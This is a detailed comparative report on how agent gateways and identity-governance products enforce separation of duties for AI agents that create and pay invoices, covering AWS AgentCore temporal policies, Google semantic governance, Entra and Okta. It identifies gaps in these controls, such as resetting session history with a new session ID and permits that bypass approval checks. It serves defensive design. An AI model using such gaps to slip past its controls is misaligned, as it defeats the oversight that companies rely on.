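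A company can use this to separate duties between agents, restricting an invoice agent to creating invoices and a payment agent to releasing payments. The list of attributes contains no tool arguments, so an Access policy can't apply a $10,000 limit or read a "created_by" field. The list doesn't contain the human user either, so an Access policy counts Ana's two agents as two parties and can't enforce rule 4.

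Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* states that the gateway can also pass the decision to an authorization engine of the customer's choice. That engine could keep a history, but the customer would be responsible for it, as with AWS's interceptors.

The other option is unusual. Google calls it semantic governance, and the gateway overview promotes it as protection against "toxic combinations of tools". Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* similarly recommends it for preventing unsafe combinations. An administrator writes a rule in plain English, and a language model decides whether each proposed tool call complies. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, this works as follows:

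1. The agent's model proposes a tool call.
2. The gateway intercepts the proposal and sends it to the policy engine with the rules and the chat history.
3. A language model compares the call with the rules and, by default, with what the user originally asked for.
4. If the verdict is "deny", the engine removes the proposed call before the answer reaches the agent.

One use Google suggests is checking that approvals have been verified before an agent submits an invoice. This is close to separation of duties, and the engine has access to some history. An administrator could write "Do not pay an invoice that the same user created", and if Ana creates and pays invoice 4711 in one conversation, the model may well detect the violation.

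On Thursday, in a new conversation with a different agent, the chat history may not include Monday's invoice. The history also has no separate list of verified actions, so if a message claims that two supervisors have approved the payment, the model has to judge whether the claim is true. That judgment can be wrong in a way that a Cedar comparison can't. Semantic governance is a sensible extra check, but for rule 2 it covers at most what happens within one conversation, and without certainty.

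### Other MCP gateways

Cloudflare's *MCP server portals* describes a single address through which users reach many MCP servers. Access to each server depends on rules about the user, group, country or condition of the device. Administrators can also turn individual tools on or off, but only for the whole portal. A company that wants clerks to create invoices and supervisors to pay them would need separate portals or separate servers. New tools are on by default, so a payment tool that a supplier adds to its server will appear in the clerks' portal unless an administrator has changed that setting.

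Cloudflare can scan calls for sensitive data. It also keeps logs and daily call counts for administrators to review, but it describes no access rule that uses them. Its feature for asking an approver for temporary access doesn't work for servers that users authorize through a portal.

An unattended agent can log in to the portal with a service token, which doesn't require a person at a browser. For this to work, the customer has to turn off individual logins to the MCP server, and the portal then uses the administrator's credential. If the server belongs to the accounting system, this brings back the problem of the shared login, and every invoice from such an agent may list the administrator as its creator.

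Cloudflare has also announced tools for detecting MCP traffic that bypasses the portal and its rules.

Kong sells a widely used gateway for web services, and its *AI MCP Proxy* extends the gateway to agents' tools. Each tool can have an allow list and a deny list of users and groups. The proxy's changelog dates this feature to December 18, 2025. Kong's *Secure Internal MCP Gateway* describes a newer version in which the users and groups can come from claims in the token.

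Two of Kong's defaults could undermine even rule 1. First, a tool with no lists is open to everybody, whereas AgentCore denies any call that no policy permits. Second, a tool's own lists completely replace the general lists. If the general list bars clerks, and an administrator gives the payment tool a list that bars only contractors, clerks can make payments again. Kong offers rate limits through separate plugins and logs each attempt, but it doesn't describe any way to make permission depend on past calls.

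Docker, like AWS, uses Cedar. Docker's *MCP policy reference* explains that an administrator chooses which users a policy covers when assigning it, and that the policy's conditions should test only the action, the resource and the context. Conditions on the principal don't match, so a policy can't compare the caller with a "created_by" field the way an AgentCore policy can. Docker's *MCP access policies* states that calls are denied by default and that a forbid rule overrides any permit, including one that requires approval. According to Docker, the gateway records each decision with the caller's identity, which would help an auditor afterwards.

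In the open-source gateway agentgateway, a rule can test the tool's name, the server it belongs to and the claims in the token. agentgateway's *MCP authorization* warns that tool arguments are not available during authorization. Like the session ID, they appear only in the logs after the call has finished, so an ordinary rule can't check a payment's amount or which invoice it is for. Learn Cloud Native (2026) shows a way around this with an extension, ExtMCP, that inspects the contents of a call. As with AWS's interceptors, the customer would have to supply any history of earlier calls.

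Envoy AI Gateway's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Gateway* lists token claims, scopes and custom expressions as the basis for its rules. MuleSoft's *MCP Attribute-Based Access Control* also uses Cedar, with rules that check the user's service tier, network address, headers and claims. These describe the caller and the call, but none of them shows who created an invoice.

| Product | What a rule can refer to | State that outlives a call | Mention of separation of duties | Date of document |
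|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore, plain Cedar rules | User or IAM identity, token claims, tool, gateway, arguments, time | Limits on calls and tokens; no history for the rules | None found | Undated; Policy released Mar 3, 2026 |
| Google Cloud Access policies | Agent, server, tool, hints, host, path | None described | None found | Undated; feature released Aug 31, 2026 |
| Google Cloud semantic governance | Anything in the user's prompt, the chat history and the proposed call | Chat history | Not by name; approvals before submitting an invoice | Undated |
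| Cloudflare MCP portals | User, group, country, device; tools on or off | Login and server choices; logs and call counts | None found | Undated; covers the July 2026 version of MCP |
| Kong AI MCP Proxy | User, group, tool | Rate limits; audit log | None found | Undated; tool lists released Dec 18, 2025 |
| Docker MCP policies | Action, resource, context | Log of decisions | None found | Undated |
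| agentgateway | Tool, server, token claims | Rate limits; access log | None found | Undated |

AWS's product now includes more than plain Cedar. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* includes rules that require an approval earlier in the same session before a transfer. Google made smaller changes to semantic governance in September 2026. Google Cloud's release notes, which run to October 21, list custom messages for denied calls and support for its network security perimeters. Neither change gives the policy engine a record of who created an invoice.

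## Session history in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

In August 2026, AWS added temporal policies to the AgentCore gateway. These are permit or forbid rules that depend on earlier events in the same session. For example, the gateway can refuse a payment because the same caller created the invoice an hour earlier. The policy engine records the events itself, so customers don't have to build a database of past actions. Customers write the rules in Dogwood, which is open source under the Apache 2.0 license (InfoQ, 2026).

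Among the gateways covered so far, only Google's semantic governance also takes earlier events into account, and it uses a language model to make the decision. A temporal policy produces a definite result, but it covers only the events in its own session.

### What the policy engine records

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists three kinds of event:

- A request event, when the engine authorizes a call. It contains the tool's inputs.
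- A response event, when the tool finishes successfully. It contains the inputs and the outputs.
- An error event, when the engine denies the call or the tool returns an error. It contains the inputs.

Each event also identifies the principal, the gateway and the session. When Ana's agent creates invoice 4711, the request event might contain the supplier and the amount. The invoice number appears only in the response event, because the accounting system assigns it.

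To find a past event, a policy names the tool, the kind of event, a time window and the values that the event's fields must have. In one of AWS's examples, with names shortened here, an agent may transfer money only to an account it has looked up within the past hour:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"transfer_funds",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"my-gateway"
)
when temporal {
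  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"get_account_balance"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.accountId: context.input.toAccount
  }
};
```

The last condition compares the destination of the current transfer with the account that the earlier lookup returned. The line above it, which AWS requires in every temporal condition, limits the search to events on the same gateway.

The policy checks the account number the model wrote against those that earlier lookups returned, so the gateway denies the transfer if the model invented the number. A plain Cedar rule on a "created_by" argument has no value from a tool to check the argument against.

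The lookup needs its own permit. If the engine denies it, the history contains an error event, which a condition on responses never matches.

### The four operators

"Formerly within" is true if a matching event happened inside the time window. "Since within" is true if a starting event happened inside the window and another condition has held ever since. "Count" gives the number of matching events, and "sum" adds up a numeric field, such as transfer amounts.

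AWS uses "count" to block a fourth transfer within five minutes, and "sum" to block transfers once their total reaches 3,000. Both include the request under review, so after allowing two transfers of 1,000 each, the engine denies a third that would bring the total to 3,000.

Including the current request can cause mistakes. Suppose a company tries to enforce a one-minute pause between transfers by forbidding any transfer that follows a transfer request. Every transfer would match its own request, so the engine would never allow one. AWS's version instead checks for a completed response, which the current transfer does not have yet.

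### AWS's mutual-exclusion and approval examples

The example closest to separation of duties makes two tools mutually exclusive for two minutes. One of its two policies is:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"get_transaction_history",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"my-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 2m AgentCore::Action::"transfer_funds"::request{
    eventResource: resource
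  }
};
```

The other policy swaps the two tools, because a single policy would block only one order. Both match request events, so the block starts as soon as the engine authorizes the first call, even if the tool then fails. AWS gives these results, assuming that other policies permit both tools:

| Calls in one session, within two minutes | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer funds, then get transaction history | Allow | Deny |
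| Get transaction history, then transfer funds | Allow | Deny |

A company could replace these tools with "create invoice" and "release payment" and lengthen the window, but the resulting session rule would also block legitimate payments. After creating invoice 4711, Ana couldn't pay invoice 4712 in the same session, even though Ben created it, because the policy doesn't compare invoice numbers.

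The second example makes an approval valid for one transfer. AWS reuses its demonstration tools, so a balance lookup plays the part of the approval. The condition is:

```
when temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"transfer_funds"::response{ eventResource: resource }
  since within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"get_account_balance"::response{ eventResource: resource }
}
```

It holds if an approval came within the past hour and no transfer has finished since then. A completed transfer therefore uses up the approval:

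| Calls in one session, in order | Decision on the transfer |
|---|---|
| Approval, then a transfer | Allow |
| A second transfer without a new approval | Deny |
| A new approval, then a transfer | Allow |

This stops an agent from using one approval for a series of payments. It doesn't show that a second person approved anything, because the approval is a tool call in the same session as the transfer, and on an authenticated gateway each session belongs to one principal.

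### Who decides where a session begins

AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that the calling application chooses a session ID, made of letters, digits and hyphens, and sends it with every request. The first request with a new ID creates the session. Nobody can close a session explicitly, and it expires after 24 hours without activity.

The gateway combines the session ID with the caller's authenticated identity. If Ana and Ben both send the ID "invoice-run-1", each gets a separate history. Ben therefore can't use up Ana's limits, but no session can contain the actions of two people.

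On a gateway without authentication, everyone who sends the same ID shares one history. AWS describes temporal policies on such gateways as advisory only.

The application's developer chooses how much work a session covers. AWS recommends a new session ID for each conversation, but an ID can also cover one task, such as processing an order, or everything a user does. If the application uses a new ID for every request, the policies have no history to evaluate.

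Letting the caller choose the session ID seriously weakens separation of duties. AWS acknowledges this weakness in its rate-limit example, which it describes as "not a security control against a determined caller". A new session starts a new count, and it also lacks the old session's record that Ana created an invoice.

The caller is normally an application, not the language model. In AWS's code samples, the program sets the ID before the agent calls any tools. A company can control the ID if it runs the program on its own servers. But if Ana can connect to the gateway from her laptop with her own token and script, she can choose a new ID whenever she likes.

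### Keeping Ana's identity when agents call tools

Ana's request may pass through the gateway twice, first when she contacts an agent and again when the agent calls the accounting tool. Without further information, the second call would appear to come from the agent.

For agents on AgentCore Runtime, AWS's hosting service, AWS solves this with a workload access token:

1. The gateway receives Ana's request and creates a token containing her identity and the session ID.
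2. It passes the token to Runtime along with the request.
3. When the agent calls the tool, Runtime exchanges the token for a new one with the same identity and session ID.
4. The gateway reads the new token and evaluates the call against Ana's history.

AWS signs the token, which is valid for 15 minutes, and the agent can't alter it.

The chain works only within one AWS account and one Region, AWS's term for a geographic group of data centers. A company that keeps purchasing and payments in separate accounts can't trace Ana's request from one to the other. If her request passes through the company's own infrastructure, such as another vendor's gateway, the company has to write code there to forward the token.

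The gateway also needs permission to obtain the token. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that temporal policy enforcement "fails" without this permission. It is unclear whether the gateway then blocks calls or lets them through, so customers should test this before relying on the policies.

### Limits on history and policies

AWS quotas limit a condition to looking back 24 hours, a policy to three temporal operators, and a policy engine to 25 temporal policies.

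The 24-hour limit weakens separation of duties most, because many invoices remain unpaid for weeks. The other quotas matter more for rules that require several approvers.

Adding or updating a temporal policy also ends every active session that uses temporal policies on that engine. The next request with an old session ID fails, and the application must start a new session with an empty history. AWS says this is because the recorded events may no longer fit the rules. Resetting the history is reasonable for a transfer limit, but it is a problem for rule 2. If an administrator changes an unrelated temporal policy at noon on Monday, the engine can no longer use its record that Ana created invoice 4711 that morning.

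### A policy for rule 2

AWS doesn't publish a policy for rule 2, but its documented syntax is enough to write one:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ReleasePayment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"finance-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"CreateInvoice"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.invoiceId: context.input.invoiceId
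  }
};
```

This policy and the cases below are based on an analysis of AWS's documents, not a laboratory test. The policy blocks payment of an invoice if the invoice was created in the same session within the past 24 hours. It doesn't need to compare the payer with the creator, because every event in an authenticated session belongs to the same principal. The company also needs ordinary policies that permit creating and paying invoices.

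The policy has to match response events, because the request to create an invoice has no invoice number yet. This leaves a small gap because, according to AWS, the engine records a response shortly after the call finishes. AWS tells customers to wait for the record before making a call that depends on it. If the engine records an approval late, it wrongly blocks a transfer, which is safe, but if it records an invoice's creation late, it wrongly allows the payment. An agent would have to be very quick to pay before the record appears, but a control shouldn't depend on the agent waiting.

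The comparison also requires both invoice numbers to be in the same format. If the accounting system treats "4711" and "04711" as the same invoice, the agent could create the invoice under one number and pay it under the other.

### Invoice 4711 in five cases

In the table's example, Ana creates the invoice on Monday morning. She and Ben both have permission to pay invoices, and nobody changes the temporal policies during the week.

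| Attempt to pay invoice 4711 | Relevant history | Gateway's decision | Decision under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Monday, same session | Ana created 4711 | Deny | Deny |
| Ana, Monday, new session ID | None | Allow | Deny |
| Ana, Monday, new conversation with a stable per-user ID | Ana created 4711 | Deny | Deny |
| Ana, Thursday, stable per-user ID | None within 24 hours | Allow | Deny |
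| Ben, Monday, same session ID as Ana | None for Ben | Allow | Allow |

Within a single session, the policy enforces rule 2. It blocks Ana from paying invoice 4711 but lets her pay invoice 4712, which Ben created. This is better than mutual exclusion, which would block both.

The new session is a more worrying case because it is easy to start. AWS recommends a new ID for each conversation, so in an application that follows the recommendation, Ana only has to close the chat and open another one.

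A stable ID for each user closes this gap for a day. AWS suggests deriving it from the user's ID, for example with a hash, a calculation that always turns the same input into the same string. But all of Ana's work then shares one session. AWS's launch post for temporal policies, *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, states that a session can have only one authorization request in progress at a time, and recommends keeping sessions narrow. Several agents working for Ana at once might therefore have to wait for each other.

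By Thursday, the stable ID no longer helps. If Ana was inactive for 24 hours, her session has expired. If she worked every day, the session is still open, but Monday's event is too old for any condition to match. An ID for each invoice or purchase order would have the same limit.

The engine correctly allows Ben's payment because his own history is empty. It has no information about who created the invoice, so it would also allow Ana's payment if she made it under a second identity with an empty history.

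OASIS refuses an approval when there is no record of who raised the order. That safeguard would not work with this history, because Ben's session can include an invoice's creation only if he created it. If the engine required a creation record, it would block Ben and everyone else who may legitimately pay the invoice.

The documented temporal policy feature therefore enforces rule 2 only within one session and for at most 24 hours. For Thursday's payment, the customer still has to supply the history.

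### Asking the accounting system before each payment

One way to supply it is through a tool that the agent must call before it pays. The company could write a tool called "CheckInvoice" that looks up the invoice's creator in the accounting system, compares that person with the caller, and returns whether they are different. The policy would then permit a payment only after a successful check:

```
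permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ReleasePayment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"finance-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 5m AgentCore::Action::"CheckInvoice"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.invoiceId: context.input.invoiceId,
    output.differentCreator: true
  }
};
```

In an example of the same form, AWS permits a sale of shares only after an approval tool has returned "approved: true" for the same stock and number of shares.

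On Thursday, Ana's agent calls CheckInvoice, the tool finds her name on the invoice, and the payment fails. The check succeeds for Ben. If an agent skips the check, the payment fails. The 24-hour limit and new sessions don't matter, because the tool looks up the invoice's creator each time and the accounting system keeps the long-term record.

The tool must know that Ana is calling, so an interceptor like Teleport's would have to add her identity to the call.

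A neater design would have the tool return the creator's name and the policy compare it with the caller's. AWS describes comparing an event's fields with values from the current request, but its examples use only the gateway, tool inputs and fixed text or numbers. No example compares a returned name with an identity in the caller's token, so the documentation doesn't establish that this would work.

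With CheckInvoice, AgentCore is graded "possible if the customer supplies the history" for all of rule 2. An interceptor with a database gets the same grade, but with CheckInvoice the company doesn't have to keep a second record of who created what.

### Rule 3 and the names of the approvers

An AWS example permits a call after at least two matching events. AWS warns in its documentation that "count" counts events, not distinct principals, and can't enforce approval by different parties. Two approvals from the same supervisor would therefore satisfy the example's condition.

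Each principal has a separate history, so approvals that supervisors give in their own sessions also don't appear in Ben's history when he tries to pay invoice 4711.

A tool output could get around this. Ben's agent would call a tool named "RequestApproval", which contacts a supervisor, waits for an answer and returns the supervisor's name. Because Ben's agent made the call, the approval would appear in Ben's session, and his history would contain one response naming Carla and another naming Dev.

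The policy still has to check that the names differ. Using only forms that AWS demonstrates, it could join two "formerly within" conditions with "and" to require one approval from "Carla" and one from "Dev". But each possible pair of supervisors would need its own policy. Seven supervisors would need 21 policies, and eight would need 28, which is more than an engine can hold.

A better method is to copy the Racal-Guardata device and divide the supervisors into a green team and a yellow team. RequestApproval would return the approver's team, and the payment policy would have this condition:

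```
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"RequestApproval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.invoiceId: context.input.invoiceId,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.team: "green"
  }
  && formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"RequestApproval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.invoiceId: context.input.invoiceId,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
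    output.team: "yellow"
  }
}
```

If nobody belongs to both teams, the approvals must come from two people. Matching the amount prevents the agent from getting approval for $12,000 and then paying $18,000. The policy has room for one more operator, which could require CheckInvoice to cover rule 2 as well. A separate policy could handle payments of up to $10,000.

RequestApproval would have to refuse an approval from the invoice's creator and verify who is approving. If it relied on the agent to report that Carla had agreed, her name in the output would not prove that she had.

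Both approvals and the payment must happen in one session within 24 hours. If Carla approves on Tuesday and Dev on Thursday, Carla's approval is too old. The company could store approvals elsewhere and have a tool report at payment time that two valid ones exist. AgentCore would then check only that the tool reported this.

Rule 3 therefore also gets the grade "possible if the customer supplies the history". A tool that identifies the approver can supply the missing information, but most of the separation then happens inside the tool.

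### Rule 4 and Ana's two agents

AgentCore does better when one person uses two agents. Suppose Ana's invoice agent and payment agent both run on AgentCore Runtime in the same account and Region, and she reaches both through the gateway with her own token. The workload access token identifies her as the user of both agents. If the agents also share a session ID, the creation and the payment are in the same history, and the rule 2 policy blocks the payment.

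That improves on comparing agent identities, but two separate applications would normally generate different session IDs, which would split Ana's history in two. To prevent this, the company would have to make both applications derive the session ID from her user ID in the same way.

The arrangement fails if the payment agent signs in under its own IAM identity, as it might for a nightly payment run that starts without a user.

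AgentCore therefore enforces rule 4 within a shared session for up to 24 hours, if both agents pass on Ana's identity. With CheckInvoice, the agents don't need to share a session, but they still have to pass on her identity.

### Where the launch post differs from the documentation

AWS's launch post states that the gateway generates a session ID if a request has none. According to AWS's current documentation, the gateway doesn't generate one, and the request fails if the engine contains a temporal policy. Rejecting the request is safer, because a generated ID would give each such request a new, empty history.

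The launch post also lists the first 100 temporal policies on each engine as included in the price, but the documented maximum is 25. This analysis follows the documentation on both points.

A third difference could undermine an approval rule. The launch post describes a banking agent that needs an advisor's approval for any trade above $25,000. Another policy permits a trade if the agent has fetched a market price within the past 30 seconds. According to the post, a request proceeds if "all policies permit", but under the documented rules, one applicable permit is enough unless a forbid policy overrides it. Those rules would let the agent make a $30,000 trade with a recent price and no approval.

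The CheckInvoice policy has the same risk, because any other policy that permits payments would bypass it. A company should write separation rules as forbid policies where it can. Otherwise, it must make sure every permit for the payment tool contains the required checks.

The launch post's mutual-exclusion example is also unreliable. Its policy restricts selling a security after buying it, but the table of expected results is for buying after selling.

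### Changes since August

AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) list no changes to temporal policies from September through late November, but they describe two other controls that don't depend on the policy session.

Since August, the gateway's rate limits have been able to count requests by an identity claim in the caller's token, so Ana can't reset the count by choosing a new session ID. But the limits only count requests over seconds or minutes, and the gateway lets a request through if the limiter has an error.

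AgentCore's harness runs agents without custom orchestration code. Since September, its customers have been able to use their own function to allow or deny a tool call before it happens. The function is another place where they can check a history that they keep themselves.

On December 1, at its re:Invent conference, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that turns a company's written rules into mathematical logic. AWS intends it to prove that agents will stay within those rules (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). It also blocks tool calls that violate them (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*).

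Greenlight might help with rule 1. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reported that Greenlight looks for combinations of access that could let an agent do something unintended. "Create invoice" and "release payment" would be an obvious combination to test.

CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report, adds that Greenlight works with AgentCore gateways and that its rules can depend on earlier events in a task. Support for multi-agent systems is still to come. The report quotes the analyst Frank Dickson, who pointed out that the proofs assume tools report their actions accurately. Greenlight also can't identify managers unless a rule or a tool call provides that information.

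None of this coverage describes a history that lasts beyond one task or combines the actions of several people. Ana's payment on Thursday would still need a record from another source.

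## Conflict checks when an agent is given access

Identity governance software from vendors such as Microsoft, Okta, SailPoint and Saviynt can enforce rule 1 before an agent makes any calls. When someone requests or assigns access, the software compares the new permission with the permissions the identity already has.

Vendors built conflict checks for employees. It is less clear whether the checks also run for agents, or whether they count an agent's permissions together with those of the person who directs it.

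### Access packages for agents

Entra, Microsoft's identity platform, gives an AI agent its own account, called an agent identity. Companies can grant permissions to agents through access packages, which are bundles that an identity can request and hold for a limited time. According to Microsoft, a package for agents can contain:

- membership of security groups
- directory roles, which are administrative roles in Entra itself
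- API permissions, which let the agent call another application's functions under OAuth

Packages can't assign application roles, SAP roles or SharePoint site roles to an agent. This matters for accounts payable because many companies keep their books in SAP. If "create invoice" and "release payment" are SAP roles, the company has to grant them another way, and a check on packages won't detect the conflict between them.

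Groups are a partial workaround for this. *Control 2.26*, a guide for financial firms that use Microsoft's agents, recommends giving a security group access to a SharePoint site and then using a package to put the agent in the group. The same method would work for an accounting system that sets permissions by Entra group.

An agent can get a package in three ways:

1. The agent requests it through a program call when it needs the access.
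2. The agent's sponsor, the person accountable for its purpose and access, requests it on the agent's behalf.
3. An administrator assigns it directly.

Requests go to the approvers named in the package's policy, which can require up to three stages of approval. The access ends on its expiry date unless the sponsor asks for an extension, which may need a new approval.

### The incompatibility setting

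Microsoft's *Configure separation of duties checks for an access package in entitlement management* describes how Entra enforces static rules. For each package, an administrator can list other packages and security groups as incompatible. A user who has one of those packages or belongs to one of those groups can't request the new package. If the conflict is with another package, an administrator can't assign the new package either until someone removes the old assignment.

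Suppose a company has two packages, "Invoice entry" and "Payment release". An incompatibility only blocks access to the package that lists it. If only "Payment release" lists "Invoice entry" as incompatible, someone who enters invoices can't get payment access, but someone who already releases payments can still get invoice access. To prevent both, the company has to add the incompatibility to both packages.

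The setting is a preventive control for new assignments but only a detective control for conflicts that already exist. Entra counts the users who hold both packages and lets an administrator download their names, but those users keep their access. They can't request it again, so the overlap may end when one of the assignments expires.

For exceptions, Microsoft suggests creating a third package that combines the conflicting permissions. It can have an extra approval stage, a shorter expiration period or more frequent reviews, and auditors can easily see who holds it.

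This works because the check compares packages and groups, not the permissions inside them. Like ANSI's limit on roles, it therefore misses an "Accounts payable" package that mistakenly contains both permissions, and Microsoft describes no warning for this case.

### Whether the check covers agents

Microsoft's documentation doesn't make clear whether conflict checks apply to agents. The configuration page refers only to users, but its wording is almost the same as in the 2024 edition, which predates agent identities, so the text may be out of date.

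Microsoft's page on access packages for agents covers requests, approvals and expiry but doesn't mention separation of duties. *Agent Access Packages* (2026), from Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that an August edit added steps for requesting a package for another user but nothing about conflicts.

The best evidence that the check covers agents is Microsoft's workshop guidance, *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments*. It describes sending all agents' resource assignments through packages with approvals, expiry dates and "separation of duties checks". But it gives no example of a blocked agent, and its references don't include the page that explains the incompatibility setting.

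A rule for "users" may not cover agents. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, whose summaries are AI-generated, reports that a policy for all users in Conditional Access, Entra's system of sign-in rules, doesn't apply to agents' user accounts. Administrators have to select agents separately.

*Troubleshooting*, a companion to *Control 2.26*, lists reasons assigning a package to an agent might fail, and a separation-of-duties conflict isn't among them. This is weak evidence, since the guide could easily leave out a rare error.

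The check probably covers agents, because they receive packages through the same system as people. But Microsoft mentions agent coverage only in passing and doesn't document the mechanism. For rule 1, Entra therefore gets the grade "enforced by a documented feature" for people and "announced without a documented mechanism" for agents.

A customer could settle this quickly by giving a test agent "Invoice entry" and then trying to add "Payment release" by each of the three routes.

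### Rule 1 with permissions from other sources

Even if that test succeeds, the check covers only some of the ways an agent gets permissions. In the table, Ana's invoice agent already has "Invoice entry", and the company has marked each of the two packages as incompatible with the other.

| How the agent gets permission to pay | Result in Entra |
|---|---|
| It requests "Payment release", or someone requests or assigns it | Blocked, if the check covers agents |
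| It held both packages before the company added the rule | Agent keeps both |
| It receives a package containing both permissions | Allowed, unless someone has listed that package as incompatible |
| An administrator adds it to the payment group directly | No package check |
| An administrator grants it the API permission directly | No package check |
| It inherits the permission from its blueprint | No package check |

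Entra creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint. According to Microsoft, agents can inherit delegated permissions from the blueprint, and these permissions let them act for a user.

Microsoft also lets agents get API permissions through a user's consent or an administrator's grant. It blocks some high-risk permissions, such as full control of directory roles, but only in Microsoft Graph, the company's own API. These blocks wouldn't stop someone from granting an agent payment access in a separate accounting system.

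Marking groups as incompatible catches the conflict in only one order. If the "Invoice entry" package lists the payment group as incompatible, an agent already added directly to that group can't request the package. But if the agent gets "Invoice entry" first and an administrator then adds it directly to the payment group, Entra's package check doesn't run because no one has requested a package.

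*Control 2.26* tells firms to give their highest-risk agents access only through packages. The firm still has to verify that staff follow this instruction. Microsoft's report of changes to application roles made outside packages is another detective control.

Entra can also create a user account for an agent alongside its agent identity, and the two accounts can hold different permissions. An administrator could assign "Invoice entry" to the agent identity and "Payment release" to the user account. A check that examines one account at a time would find no conflict, although the same agent could do both jobs.

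In Microsoft Foundry, a service for building agents, unpublished agents in the same project share one identity. If a project contains an invoice agent and a payment agent, that identity needs both agents' permissions, which breaks rule 1. Publishing each agent gives it its own identity.

The permissions on an agent's identity also matter only if the agent uses that identity to reach the accounting system. While agent identities were in preview, Microsoft listed as a known issue that agents built in Copilot Studio, its low-code tool, didn't use these identities to log in to connectors or tools. So an accounting connector would have used another credential, whose permissions the agent's packages didn't limit.

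Microsoft began moving Copilot Studio agents to agent identities automatically in September 2026, according to Entra Diff. Its summary doesn't cover connectors, so a company should check which identity the accounting system receives.

### When one agent may hold both permissions

A small company might decide that one agent should both enter and pay invoices. It creates a combined package, and a manager approves it for the agent. This is a legitimate exception to rule 1, but enforcing rule 2 then depends entirely on another control.

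On Monday, Ana creates invoice 4711 through this agent. On Thursday, she asks the same agent to pay it. Nobody requests a package on Thursday, so Entra's conflict check doesn't run. Running it again wouldn't help, because the agent's permissions haven't changed.

The package's three approval stages don't satisfy rule 3 either. The approvers decide whether the agent may have payment access, perhaps months before anyone creates invoice 4711. They don't approve the $18,000 payment for that invoice. The grade for access packages on rules 2 and 3 is "no support found".

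Short-lived access creates another gap, the same one the bank teller promoted to auditor could exploit. If the agent's "Invoice entry" package expires on Tuesday, the agent can request "Payment release" on Thursday.

A company could create a group of all agents that have recently entered an invoice and mark the group as incompatible with "Payment release". That would close the gap, but it would also stop those agents from requesting access to pay invoices they didn't enter.

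### Okta's rules for people and reviews for agents

Okta's *Separation of duties* gives an example close to rule 1, a person who can both create and pay invoices. According to Okta's *Create separation of duties rules*, an administrator writes a rule as two lists of entitlements, Okta's term for permissions within an application. Each list can require any one of its entitlements or all of them, and a user who matches both lists has a conflict. For rule 1, one list would contain "create invoice" and the other "release payment".

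When a request would cause a conflict, a company can have Okta allow it, allow it with special settings, or block it. Only blocking prevents the conflict. For conflicts that already exist, Okta offers certification campaigns, in which reviewers decide whether users should keep their access.

The block can miss conflicts between pending requests, because Okta compares each request only with the access the requester holds when they submit it. If Ana requests both permissions before anyone has granted either, neither request conflicts with her existing access. Okta tells approvers to check a requester's other open requests before granting access, and to run regular campaigns to find conflicts they miss.

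Okta's rules also apply to one application at a time, so they can't cover the Texas conflict between entering a payment in one system and changing a supplier's bank details in another. Entra can cover such a conflict for people, because its check compares whole packages and a package can contain access to several applications.

Okta is still extending the feature with rules based on group membership, which Okta (2026) lists as an early-access release in November. The rules detect conflicts when users request membership or when someone grants it to them.

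Agents get access reviews instead of conflict checks. Okta's *Certify AI agents* describes campaigns in which a reviewer decides whether an agent should keep its connections to resources, but it doesn't mention conflict rules. The reviewer might not be independent. According to Okta's *Create identity campaigns to certify resource connections*, a campaign that assigns reviews to the resource owner sends them to the agent's owner, so if Ana owns the invoice agent, she would review its access herself.

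In Okta's developer documentation, *Risk Rules*, a rule tests the permissions of a "principal", a term that could include agents, but the example of a conflict assessment uses a person. Okta's April datasheet on its agent product (Okta, 2026) lists access requests, reviews, deactivation and logs, but not separation of duties.

Okta has also announced a feature for AWS that will track the permissions of developers, workloads and agents "while maintaining separation of duties", but it doesn't explain how. For rule 1, its grade for agents is therefore "announced without a documented mechanism". For people within one application, Okta gets the top grade if the customer blocks conflicting requests, though simultaneous requests remain a gap.

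### Oracle and Ping Identity

Oracle's software can detect a single role that contains both permissions. *Overview of Provisioning Rules* describes how the software creates a rule for each pair of conflicting roles. When an administrator edits a role, the software can search all the roles beneath it and report conflicts. It would find the "Accounts payable" bundle that Entra's package check misses.

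Oracle can also check roles when users receive them, but the customer has to connect the check to its own process for granting access. Until then, the rules don't stop anyone from getting two conflicting roles separately.

Microsoft's finance software checks for conflicts without extra programming. According to Microsoft, an administrator can't put conflicting duties into one role, and gets an error when giving a user two conflicting roles. The administrator can then deny the second role or allow it anyway.

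Ping Identity's *Configure compliance policies* describes rules about conflicting entitlements in end users' access requests. According to the company's *Segregation of Duties*, administrators can allow a violation, remedy it or record an exception. A request that causes a conflict may therefore still succeed, depending on the policy.

| Product | What the software does about conflicts | Public documentation on conflict checks for agents |
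|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra | Blocks new packages; lists existing overlaps | Workshop guidance mentions checks but no mechanism |
| Okta | Can block requests within one application; finds existing conflicts in reviews | Future AWS feature, with no mechanism described |
| Oracle | Reports conflicts within roles; checks users if the customer connects it | None found |
| Ping Identity | Checks access requests; can allow, except or remedy violations | None found |

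### Adding up a person's access and their agents' access

The documentation for these products doesn't describe any check that combines a person's permissions with those of their agents. A product would need such a check to detect the conflict involving Ana's two agents when someone assigns their access.

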